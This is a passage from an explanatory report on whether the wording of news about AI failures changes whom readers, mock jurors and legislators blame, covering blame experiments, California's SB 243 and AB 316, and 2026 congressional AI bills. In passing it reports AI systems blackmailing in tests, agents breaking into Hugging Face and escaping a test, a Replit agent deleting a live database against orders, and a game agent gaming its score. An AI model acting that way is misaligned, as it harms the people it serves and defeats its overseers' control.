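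The survey ended in August 2024, nine months before the headlines about Claude and blackmail and almost two years before the Hugging Face break-in. When respondents warmly described AI as a teacher or friend, few people had read about an agent doing anything alarming on its own. The public's view of AI may have changed a great deal since then. A poll only on whether people are worried about AI would reveal little about that change, because someone can worry about fraud, unemployment or killer robots without having any idea of misalignment.

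No study found so far tests whether stories about AI failures teach readers what misalignment is. Both sides of the AP dispute make arguments that depend on how readers understand a word, but they have mostly relied on their own intuitions. The locked folder example would be a reasonable way to test readers' understanding. Researchers could show each of the three payroll leads to a different group, tell everyone that the firm has now hidden its answers, and ask what the assistant will do with the next job.

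## Does a story's wording change whom readers blame?

Both sides of the AP dispute assume that readers respond to wording. Experiments can test this, but researchers first have to separate two things that usually vary together in news stories.

The three dental leads, for instance, report different facts. Someone who blames the company after reading the company-blame lead may be reacting to the missing confirmation step rather than to the wording. To measure the effect of wording alone, researchers have to give two groups the same facts in different words.

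There is good evidence that blame depends heavily on who chose the harmful act. There is less evidence about wording, and most of it suggests that wording has little or no effect.

### When the facts change

The fictional bank theft that Carro and Lagnado used to study the developer's role was part of a series of five experiments published in March 2026. British and American participants read that a widely used AI system had hacked hundreds of accounts at "Zonda National Bank". They rated how much blame each party deserved separately, from 0 to 100, so a participant could give every party 100.

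In the first experiment, a user called Henry Brown asks the system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides to rob a bank. The 50 participants gave the AI a mean blame score of 78.4 and Brown 45. In the second experiment, one group read that Brown had told the system to break into accounts, and gave the AI a mean score of 47.4 and Brown 86.7. Another group in the second experiment read nearly the original story and gave scores close to the original ones, so the reversal was not due to a difference between the two experiments' samples.

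| What participants read | Blame for AI | Blame for Brown | Blame for developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown asks for money, AI chooses to hack (first experiment) | 78.4 | 45.0 | |
| The same, with a detail about Brown's political plans | 73.7 | 49.7 | |
| Brown orders the hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 | |
| AI sets its own goal and chooses to hack | 73.2 | 49.4 | |
| AI asks for money, Brown chooses to hack | 25.9 | 93.9 | |
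| AI orders the hacking, Brown does it | 57.3 | 87.1 | |
| Brown asks for money, AI chooses to hack, developer had skipped tests | 68.5 | 36.4 | 82.2 |
| Brown orders the hacking, developer had ignored a warning | 49.2 | 87.5 | 77.8 |

Giving the AI still more independence did not change how much participants blamed it, apparently because blame depended on who had chosen the crime. In one version, the AI hacked the bank because it had begun to seek influence in society, a goal nobody had given it, and participants blamed it about as much as when Brown had asked for money.

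Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. When Brown chose the crime himself, his score was 93.9, about 20 points higher than the AI's for the same choice. The gap was larger when one party was following orders. An AI that hacked the bank on Brown's orders got 47.4, while Brown got 87.1 for doing it on the AI's orders. People seem to excuse an AI, but not a person, for following orders. Companies train many AI systems to refuse exactly this kind of request, so the difference can't be justified by assuming that software is unable to refuse.

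These experiments changed the story's wording as well as its facts. When the AI chose the crime, it "took the initiative" and "figured out on its own" what to do. Brown was called "a malicious user" when he ordered the crime, and the AI was called "the rogue AI system" when it did. Some of the difference in blame could therefore come from the phrasing. Most of it probably does not, because readers would surely blame a man who orders a bank robbery whether or not the writer calls him malicious, but the experiments were not designed in a way that lets us measure how much does.

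In the developer experiment, when the story said that the developer had skipped security tests, participants blamed the developer more than the AI, even though the AI had chosen the crime and carried it out. This is encouraging for reporters who want to hold companies responsible. Matthias's responsibility gap is a claim about whom people can fairly blame, so a survey of whom they do blame can't refute it.

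The evidence is weaker for Carro and Lagnado's conclusion that mentioning the developer reduces blame on the user but not on the AI. They compare Brown's score of 36.4 in the developer story with his 49.7 in the second experiment, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The second experiment's story included a paragraph about Brown wanting money for a political campaign, which may have made him look worse. The developer story left that paragraph out. The first experiment's story didn't have it either, and Brown scored 45 there, about 9 points above his score in the developer story. Samples of this size could easily differ by that much through chance. However, the developer story also said that Brown had left the AI running while he went grocery shopping, which should have raised his score.

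The last experiment comes closest to testing the effect of wording. Brown again asks only for money, but the story explains that the AI consists of a language model, which plans, and an "agentic tool", which acts. Brown's blame fell to 28.2, well below his score in either earlier version, although he had done nothing different. Participants gave the language model 69.9 and the tool 79.3. Listing more parts of the AI seems to have made the person look less important, though the extra detail made almost no difference when Brown ordered the crime. If news stories have the same effect, a reporter who carefully explains how an agent works may unintentionally reduce the blame on its user.

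### Blaming the machine and the company together

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found little sign that people blame a company less when they also blame its AI system. Critics of the machine-as-actor account often assume that they do, treating blame as a fixed amount to be divided between the two. The three studies asked 1,153 Americans about an AI system that turned down a job applicant or wrongly classed an emergency patient as non-critical. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the organisation using it each deserved, from 0 to 6. They blamed the developer and the organisation heavily in every scenario, and many blamed the AI as well.

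Different facts raised blame for different parties. When the AI explained that it had rejected the applicant because she was a woman, participants blamed the developer much more and the employer somewhat more, but their blame for the AI hardly changed. When the patient died instead of receiving medication, blame rose most for the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people judge each party by what it controls, since a developer decides how the system reaches and explains its decisions, while a hospital decides where to rely on it.

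Blame for the AI depended mostly on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine. Participants explained their scores after giving them, and the researchers sorted the explanations. People who stressed the machine's role gave it about 1.8 points more blame than others did, and people who rejected the idea of blaming software gave it about 1.4 points less. A statistical model that included these explanations accounted for 44 percent of the variation in blame for the AI, compared with 3 percent for one without them. This is partly circular, because participants were justifying scores they had just given. Still, it suggests that many readers already have a settled view of machines that one article may not change.

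Participants who stressed the AI's role also blamed the developer slightly more. If blaming the AI protected the developer, they should have blamed the developer less. But this is only a correlation, and some people could simply be harsher on everyone.

In the third study, some participants read an extra sentence saying that the AI had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. Matthias derived the responsibility gap from nearly the same fact. The sentence did not significantly change how much participants blamed anyone, but Lima and colleagues regard this part of the study as a failure, because it barely changed how much control participants thought the developer had. That change was reported as statistically significant, but it was tiny. The result suggests that one accurate sentence about machine learning will not persuade people that the developer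 has lost control, and it doesn't show how they would assign blame if they believed that.

People discussing real incidents also blame several parties. Franklin, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2023), in *Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems*, collected tweets from the month after several well-known failures, including the Uber crash in Tempe and an algorithm that predicted British students' A-level grades. In the 563 tweets that held someone or something responsible, algorithms received 28 percent of the blame, companies 13 percent and governments 12 percent. The sample included some scandals that didn't involve AI, such as bribery in university admissions, so algorithms' share in AI failures alone was presumably higher.

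These people decided whom to blame without being given a made-up story or a list of possible culprits, which may be why governments rank so high. Most experiments never offer governments as an option. But we can't use the tweets to separate the effect of a report's wording from the effect of its facts, because the people tweeting had read different reports. And someone who tweeted that "the algorithm" ruined students' grades may have meant the officials who chose to use it.

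### Where the machine's share of fault goes

A newspaper reader can blame only the AI system, but an American jury has to assign the system's share of the blame to someone else, because the law does not treat the system as a person that can be at fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied what happens to that share.

The study's 199 American participants acted as jurors in two fictional cases each, out of four. In one case, which resembles the dental one, an AI system deletes business data from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups. In the first round, jurors divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36 percent gave the AI some fault in at least one case. In the deletion case, one juror assigned the AI 65 percent "because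 it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". The same juror declined to blame the company separately because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Critics of the machine-as-actor account worry about this reasoning. Another juror, who gave the AI 35 percent in the same case, added that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

The researchers then told everyone that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had divided it identically the first time, in a case about a leaked manuscript, show what could happen.

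| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Second juror, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Third juror, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. The second raised everyone's share in proportion. The third cut the company's share and raised the other two, although nobody had presented new evidence.

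If the company should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer often must for an employee, then the second and third jurors both let some of the blame "leak" to the victim or the user. By that standard, Nguyen and colleagues found leakage in 73 percent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI. The figure is 27 percent if only verdicts like the third juror's count, since the second juror hadn't singled anyone out.

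The lower figure is safer to quote, but even that may be somewhat too high. People rarely give identical numbers when they answer the same question twice, and the study had no comparison group that divided the fault again without hearing that the AI was exempt. However, jurors did not change their verdicts freely. In a third round, they saw how their percentages would turn into money under rules that sharply raise or cut a payment once someone's fault passes a threshold. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that had learned gentler rules.

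This gives the critics a plausible explanation of how a story that presents the machine as the actor could harm victims. The story would lead people to blame the machine, and when they had to withdraw that blame, they would shift some of it to the person who was hurt. Nguyen and colleagues tested only the second step, since all jurors in a given case read the same description.

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree that an AI system can't be morally responsible, but argue that institutions should treat public blame as evidence of what failed. For instance, someone who complains "I couldn't change what it decided" may be pointing to a design that gives people too little control. This is an opinion article without new data, and its advice is useful only if blame depends on what happened and not on how a reporter described it.

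The mock jurors' verdicts offer a little support for the idea that, for some jurors, blaming the AI may have been a rough way of blaming the product. In the two cases where the researchers made the company a cause of the harm, 37 and 40 percent of verdicts gave the AI some fault, compared with 16 and 10 percent in the two where the company had not contributed.

### When only the words change

The most thorough test of wording is in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, published in June 2026 by Betty Li Hou and colleagues at New York University and Boston University. They recruited Americans without training in computer science and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

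Most participants read about either large language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version of an article said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other replaced this phrase with "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers changed the wording in this way throughout but kept the content the same.

Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for small and large harms, six before reading and six different ones afterwards. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours and a customer arrives to find the place closed. If humanising language shifts blame to the AI system, the system should have moved up the ranking more among participants who had read the humanising version.

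Hou and colleagues report the results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 7 in favour of no effect means the results are seven times as likely if the wording has no effect as if it has an effect in the range the researchers considered plausible.

By convention, a factor above 3 counts as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong. With the two technologies combined, the factors in favour of no effect were 6.7 for the user's responsibility, 6.4 for the developer's and 7.3 for the AI's. In every group, the average ranks changed by about a tenth of a place or less.

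The result is less firm for language models, which most recent stories about chatbots and agents involve. For these models alone, the factors were 4.9 for the developer, 2.6 for the user and 2.8 for the AI, and the last two are inconclusive. The factors also depend on how large an effect the researchers expected. Hou and colleagues treated a shift of a quarter of a place as small but meaningful, and when they assumed half that, all three results became inconclusive. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a moderate shift in blame than against a slight one.

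To check whether a few pages of reading can change people's minds, the researchers gave another 97 people excerpts about the dangers of AI, including Anthropic's account of the blackmail tests and a passage on Tay. Afterwards, these readers had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of 37).

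But the danger text did not clearly change whom readers held responsible. The factors favoured no change for the user and the developer, and the result for the AI was inconclusive. The experiment therefore does not show that this ranking could detect a change in blame. The ranking does not capture how strongly readers blame each party, so a reader who already puts the developer first and then becomes much angrier with the developer will give the same answer as before.

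Hou and colleagues varied the wording of neutral articles about how the technology works, but everyone ranked the same harms, described in the same words. They tested whether humanising language in one text affects how people judge an unrelated failure later. This is a fair test of the worry that such language slowly distorts the public's view of AI, though only over a single session. A bigger limitation for anyone interested in news is that the study does not show whether writing "an AI agent wiped 4,000 patient records" changes whom readers blame for the loss.

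As printed, the paper's results don't support another of its claims, that frightening articles make people describe AI in more human terms. Participants described a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading, and the researchers counted their humanising phrases. They report "strong evidence" that the danger text made people use more of them, with a Bayes factor of 2.671, but by the thresholds in their own appendix, anything below 3 is inconclusive. The number may be a misprint, but readers can't check because the appendix tables of Bayes factors leave out the writing task.

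In an earlier experiment from 2024, Nanna Inie, Emily Bender and two colleagues studied trust instead of blame, testing whether people trust a product more when its description humanises it. According to Hou and colleagues, this experiment also found no overall effect, although the effect may vary with the technology and the wording. Inie and Bender oppose humanising language, so they had no obvious reason to hope for this result. Their other objections don't depend on trust, since a phrase can be inaccurate without affecting how much anyone trusts the product.

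The South Carolina experiment with "Dr A.I.", which varied the wording of the failure itself, did find an effect. Participants with less experience of AI held the medical chatbot more responsible for its dangerous advice when the text presented it as an agent. The wording made no clear difference among those with more experience. The evidence is weaker because the effect appeared in only one group and the experiment used a single invented story. But the experiment is closer to news about AI failures than Hou's explanatory articles are, and the two results are compatible. Wording may matter when it describes the event that people are judging, especially if they know little about the technology.

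Research on ordinary accidents makes it more plausible that wording affects blame. Fausey and Boroditsky found that people who read the agentive version of the candle story blamed the woman more and wanted her to pay more. The crash-story experiment that Streetsblog quoted also supports this. Both studies concerned people, who everyone agrees can be blamed. Many of Lima's participants did not think software could be blamed, so the same grammar may influence them less.

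Humanising language would help a company only if it made readers see a mind in the machine, if that impression made them blame the machine more, and if they then blamed the company less. Findings on the later steps conflict. Carro and Lagnado cite work by Minjoo Joo (2024), who found that people who perceive a mind in an AI system blame it more and hold the human involved less accountable. However, the fault that the mock jurors assigned to the AI was at most weakly related to how much thought or feeling they attributed to the AI systems they use themselves. Lima's participants also still blamed the developer when they blamed the machine. Even if "panicked" makes readers imagine a frightened agent, it is far from clear that the company benefits.

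### One incident, three stories

None of these experiments is much like reading the news. Except for the people on Twitter, participants were mostly paid volunteers from online panels. They read carefully because they expected questions, and they gave their opinions within the hour. Hou's sample had a median age of 37, and 89 percent had used a chatbot. A typical reader might see only a headline, then see the word "rogue" in twenty more over the following months. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that small effects could build up this way. The effects could also wear off as the word becomes a cliché.

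A better experiment would take one real incident with well-established facts and write it up in all three accounts. The Replit deletion would suit this. Three defensible leads would be:

- "An AI agent deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it to change nothing without permission."
- "A customer lost his live database on the ninth day of letting an AI agent build his app."
- "Replit let its AI agent delete a customer's live database."

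One set of articles would have identical text below the lead, including what the agent did, what the customer had told it and what safeguards Replit lacked. Any difference in blame would then come from the lead alone. In a second set, each article would leave out the facts that don't fit its lead, as short news items often do. Comparing the two sets would show how much a reporter's omissions influence readers. On the evidence so far, omission should affect blame more than wording does. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave Brown about 40 points more blame when they learned that he had ordered the crime, and no experiment on AI has found an effect of wording close to that size.

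Participants should rate each party's blame separately, because a ranking hides changes in degree. They should also say what should happen next, since someone can blame the agent and still want Replit to pay. The study would have to be large. Lima's team planned for about 67 people per group, enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 400 per group, or 2,400 people for the six versions.

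The researchers would then question the same people again after a week and after a month. Before the second follow-up, half of them would read the apology from Replit's chief executive and his list of new safeguards. This would test whether the first story still influences readers after they see a better explanation, which the history of the Tempe crash can't show. Some participants would already know about the deletion, so the researchers would need to ask about that and analyse those participants' answers separately.

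## Does news coverage shape AI law and regulation?

Most readers who blame an AI agent for a failure can do little about it, but legislators can write laws. News coverage could therefore matter a good deal even if it influences only a few legislators.

A common hypothesis is that the remedy lawmakers favor depends on how the news explains a failure. If they read that a machine acted on its own, they would want to limit what AI systems can do or control their release. If they read that users caused the harm, they would want penalties for misuse. If they read that a company was careless, they would want it to pay for the harm and submit to audits. In the dental case, these remedies might be a test that agents must pass before they handle medical files, fines for staff who misuse the agents, and a right for patients to sue the software company.

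There is fairly good evidence that news coverage affects whether and when lawmakers act, but poor evidence that the way it explains a failure affects which remedy they choose. The effect on remedies is hard to show partly because the remedies overlap. A legislature can't impose duties on a machine, so even a limit on what AI may do is a duty on a company.

### Attention and action

Political scientists call the first claim agenda setting. In a study published in 1972, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues in the 1968 presidential campaign, and compared the answers with how much coverage each issue got. The voters and the news ranked the issues in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.97 (1 would be perfect). The correlation does not show whether the voters agreed with what they read.

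News coverage has a weaker effect on politicians, who have other sources of information. Stefaan Walgrave and Peter Van Aelst reviewed the research in 2006 and found contradictory results. They suggested that coverage leads more easily to symbolic responses, such as speeches and questions, than to laws or spending. In 2008, Walgrave and other colleagues compared the issues in Belgian news during the 1990s with those that parliament and the government took up. Both followed the news to some extent, parliament slightly more than the government. The effect was larger for some issues, such as crime and the environment.

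Studies of this kind can't easily rule out that reporters and politicians are responding to the same events. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg addressed this problem in a 2007 study of about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. A disaster that happens during the Olympics gets less American news coverage, although the Games have no bearing on how badly the victims need help. They estimated that a disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of receiving American relief. This is strong evidence that coverage itself can influence what a government does. But officials can send relief quickly, without passing a law, so the effect on legislation is probably smaller.

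There seems to be no comparable study of AI laws. Allaham and colleagues treat the news as setting the agenda for AI policy, but they measured only the coverage. Their results suggest that the amount of coverage isn't decisive. In their sample, which ends in October 2024, the risks that got less attention included those of human-computer interaction, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. California passed a law on that subject less than a year later, after a small number of stories about individual teenagers.

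### From news story to incident record

Coverage can also reach policymakers as data. Suppose the dental practice tells only its patients about the lost records, and no reporter hears of it. The incident will probably never enter a public database. If a local newspaper runs a story, someone may submit it to the AI Incident Database. Editors there decide whether it describes a new incident, and record who allegedly built the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its members on policy, runs a monitor that uses software to collect news articles and group those about the same event. Researchers count the entries, and officials can quote the totals.

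An entry in an AI incident database depends heavily on what the reporter wrote. If a story opens by presenting the machine as the actor and never identifies the software company, an editor has little to enter under "developer". Mistakes in news stories also carry over into the entries, as when the OECD's monitor recorded Claude as the reported cause of the Minab school strike.

The totals are hard to interpret too. Chen and colleagues found that reports about robots in the AI Incident Database fell sharply after 2018, which they took as a sign that journalists had moved on to other subjects. Someone looking only at the counts could conclude that robots had become safer. Chen and colleagues attribute a drop in the database's total reports in 2022 to a data collection problem, and they warn against using the database to estimate the total number of incidents. Stanford University's AI Index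 nevertheless reported in 2025 that incidents in the database had risen by 56 percent in a year, to a record 233. The rise could be due to more failures, more reporters covering AI or more thorough editors.

Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. Allaham and colleagues found that Israeli and Indian outlets devoted a much smaller share of their risk coverage to social, economic and environmental harms than American and British outlets did. A database built from these outlets would show fewer such harms in Israel and India even if the harms were equally common in all four countries.

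Relying on companies to report on themselves may be worse, though. Allaham and colleagues point out that journalists are independent enough to uncover harms that a company would rather not discuss, and they cite the Dutch child benefit scandal as one example.

It is unclear how much these records affect legislation. Lawmakers' staff don't need a database to find a newspaper article, and in California they quoted articles directly.

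### California's law on companion chatbots

SB 243 is the clearest case of lawmakers citing news coverage. It regulates companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can serve as friends or partners. The staff analysis for an April 2025 hearing, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), quotes NPR, *The Washington Post*, the Associated Press and *The New York Times* at length about two teenagers, one of them Sewell Setzer. Staff introduced the excerpts by writing that the concern was "not just hypothetical", and said that reports of such incidents had made action more urgent.

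The sponsor, State Senator Steve Padilla, also cited news coverage. When the governor signed the bill, Padilla's office wrote in *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* that the dangers had become apparent "as stories of disastrous outcomes mount in the media". But it also pointed to the lawsuit by Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, and a federal inquiry into seven companies. Garcia had testified at several hearings and appeared with Padilla at a press conference. She might have persuaded legislators even if no newspaper had covered her son's death, and much of the coverage began with her lawsuit.

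The coverage is a weaker explanation of what the law contains. Some headlines in the staff analysis made the machine the actor, such as the AP's "An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself", which went on to attribute the claim to a lawsuit. The bill put its duties on the companies that operate chatbots. In April it would have required them to:

- submit to regular audits by a third party
- take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that encourages compulsive use
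- remind users at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human
- have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts
- pay at least $1,000 per violation to anyone injured who sued successfully

The audits and the limit on rewards were still in the bill in July, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) added stories from CNN, *Wired* and Futurism to the evidence. By September 4, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), the bill required operators to disclose that a chatbot was artificial only if a reasonable person might take it for a human, and gave them further duties toward users they knew to be minors. The law that the governor approved on October 13, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), keeps the suicide protocol and the right to sue, but not the audits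 or the limit on rewards.

The final version of the bill was weaker than July's, even though Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in late August and Padilla responded by writing to every member of the legislature. If stories that blame companies lead to audits, the bill should have become stricter over the summer. TechNet and other industry groups had opposed it, and their lobbying is a more likely reason for the cuts than news coverage. Coverage may still have helped the bill pass, which it did by 33 votes to 3 in the Senate and 59 to 1 in the Assembly.

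Citing the news can also become a habit. When California Senate Judiciary Committee staff analyzed a later bill to widen SB 243, they reused their sentence about high-profile incidents, changing "in the last year" to "in the last few years".

### Blaming the machine in court

A company could try to use the machine-as-actor account as a legal defence by arguing that its AI acted alone. The best-known case cited as an example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

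After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada argued before a tribunal that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot.

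Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that "in effect" Air Canada was suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada had also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy by following a link in the chatbot's answer, which came close to blaming the customer. Rivers rejected that argument too, because customers had no reason to think one part of the website more reliable than another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

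Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims decision. This one also wasn't a hard test of the argument because, as Rivers noted, the airline never explained why it should not be liable for what its representatives told customers.

The phrase "separate legal entity" was Rivers's summary of the airline's position. A BBC travel article wrongly attributed it to the airline, and legislative staff copied that passage into the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) as an example of a company trying to blame its AI. The reporter's error thus entered the legislative record, but it probably did little harm, because staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had quoted Rivers's own words seven weeks earlier in their *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), and they also favoured the bill.

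Under California's AB 316, a defendant sued for harm allegedly caused by AI that they "developed, modified, or used" "may not assert" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The Assembly approved the final version of the bill by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*, and it became law on October 13, 2025, the same day as SB 243. It has been in force since January 1, 2026, as California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*.

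Under the law, a defendant can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of "any other person or entity". If a dental patient sued over the lost records, neither the software company nor the practice could argue that the company's agent had acted alone, but the company could argue that the manager's instruction was careless. The section also seems to allow arguments like OpenAI's claim that Raine misused ChatGPT. Defendants who cannot blame the AI can therefore still blame the user, and some mock jurors did shift fault to a user or victim when researchers told them that an AI could not bear it.

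The Senate's staff found no case in which this defence had succeeded, and the Assembly's staff thought nobody had tried it in California, so lawmakers were not responding to its widespread use.

The Assembly's staff used machine-as-actor stories to support AB 316, a law that holds companies and users responsible, which counts against the hypothesis. They wrote that AI systems "are not responsible actors" but tools that people use. Yet to show how unpredictable these tools could be, they described GPT-4 hiring a worker to get past a captcha and a game-playing system that drove a boat in circles to collect points.

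Second, lobbying influenced the text of AB 316 more clearly than any news story did. In June, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might exclude evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. On September 2 the Senate amended the bill to clarify which defences and evidence it allowed, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The final law protects evidence on all three subjects.

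### Rogue agents in Congress

Federal lawmakers adopted the language of the 2026 coverage quickly. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, *Washington Examiner*, 2026) connected the bill to the break-in. The connection may be weaker than this suggests, because two days is very little time to draft a bill and find a sponsor from the other party.

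Attention rose again in September, when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI could threaten human survival. Senator Adam Schiff opened *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) with the week's news and wrote that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". Two days later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quoted a letter from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into websites had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do, and asked for a vote on their bill.

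But Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced that bill in the autumn of 2025, months before the break-in, so the coverage gave them a new argument for a remedy they had already chosen. Solender reports that the employees' warnings revived other existing bills in the same way. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills that members had already introduced.

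| Proposal | Backers | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluation bill, 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal | The Energy Department tests advanced AI for risks, including loss of control |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Lieu and Moran | Developers must be able to shut models down, and Homeland Security can order it in an emergency |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Senators negotiating across parties | Duty of care for companies, power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws |
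| FRONTIER Act, revised by December 2026 | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent evaluation and power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Schiff | Companies need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft, December 2026 | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, power to block release, and liability for harm to third parties |

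Some of this evidence supports the hypothesis. After months of stories about agents acting on their own, lawmakers proposed kill switches and release controls. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a second kill-switch bill and Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a ban on superintelligence. However, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test, and a plain account of the escape, without the word "rogue", could have led to the same proposals.

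The bills also combine remedies that the hypothesis separates. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft with both a duty of care and a power to block releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others, which treats the model as the actor but holds the company responsible. These bills don't fit well with the complaint, repeated in *The Other AIs* (Houser, 2026), that talk of what AI might decide to do distracts people from its makers' choices, though that may be true of public debate. Hawley and Blumenthal, for instance, wrote about rogue swarms and concluded that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

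None of these bills had become law by early December. In September, Semafor covered the Senate negotiations in Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) and, 19 days later, in Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). By September 28, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only step Congress could plausibly take before the November elections was a weak measure on electricity costs. This resembles the pattern Walgrave and Van Aelst described, in which coverage leads to letters and speeches more readily than to laws.

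Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gives ordinary political reasons for Congress's failure to set guardrails. President Trump called the danger a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves. Some Democrats and safety advocates disliked the original FRONTIER Act because it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws. They consider this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable, but Democrats were also about to take control of Congress, so it is hard to credit news coverage with much of the change.

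Houser also mentions a "flurry" of action by states and cities in September. Nobody seems to have counted these proposals or checked which ones existed before the news.

The effect of coverage that blames users is harder to test on these cases, because no user had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. A better example is the federal Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The law punishes misuse, as the hypothesis predicts, but it also requires online platforms to remove the images within 48 hours of a complaint. People had used AI to make and share such images, so lawmakers had an obvious reason to punish them regardless of how reporters described them.

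### Events, lobbying and lawsuits

The opposing view is that lawmakers respond to events, lawsuits and lobbying, and that a story's wording hardly matters. The legislative records mostly support this view. A grieving mother's testimony and an industry letter are easier to connect to the California laws than any journalist's choice of verb. In Congress, the positions of the president and the House speaker influenced September's outcome more than the phrase "rogue agent" did.

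This view understates the role of reporting, though. Few legislators would have read the chatbot's messages to Setzer if journalists had not published them. News coverage can be necessary for a law to pass even if the wording of the coverage has no effect.

Wording can influence lawmakers too. In 2018, Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel a version of Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, and found that describing the same outcomes as gains or losses strongly affected their choices. But the researchers didn't vary who the actor was, and the politicians answered alone, without staff, lobbyists or party leaders.

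To separate these causes, researchers could adapt the Olympics study. They would collect several hundred AI failures of similar severity and compare those that happened in quiet weeks with those that a war or an election pushed out of the news. If coverage itself matters, legislators should mention the failures from quiet weeks more often and propose more bills about them. This would test the effect of attention, but not the effect of the three accounts.

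Bill histories are a good place to start testing whether news coverage shapes AI law. For every state AI bill since 2023, researchers could record when each remedy first appeared in a draft and compare that date with the dates of news coverage and lobbyists' letters. A remedy that was already in the draft before an incident can't have come from stories about it. Researchers could also check whether legislators more often cite lawsuits that got little press or widely reported failures that led to no lawsuit.

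Researchers could test the effect of wording directly by running the three-lead Replit experiment on legislative staff and asking them to choose among a limit on agents, a fine for misuse, a right to sue and mandatory audits. If their choices differed by lead, that would be the first direct support for the hypothesis that wording influences policy. If they didn't, critics of the word "rogue" would have less reason to expect that changing the wording would produce better laws.

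## Does news coverage change what AI companies do and disclose?

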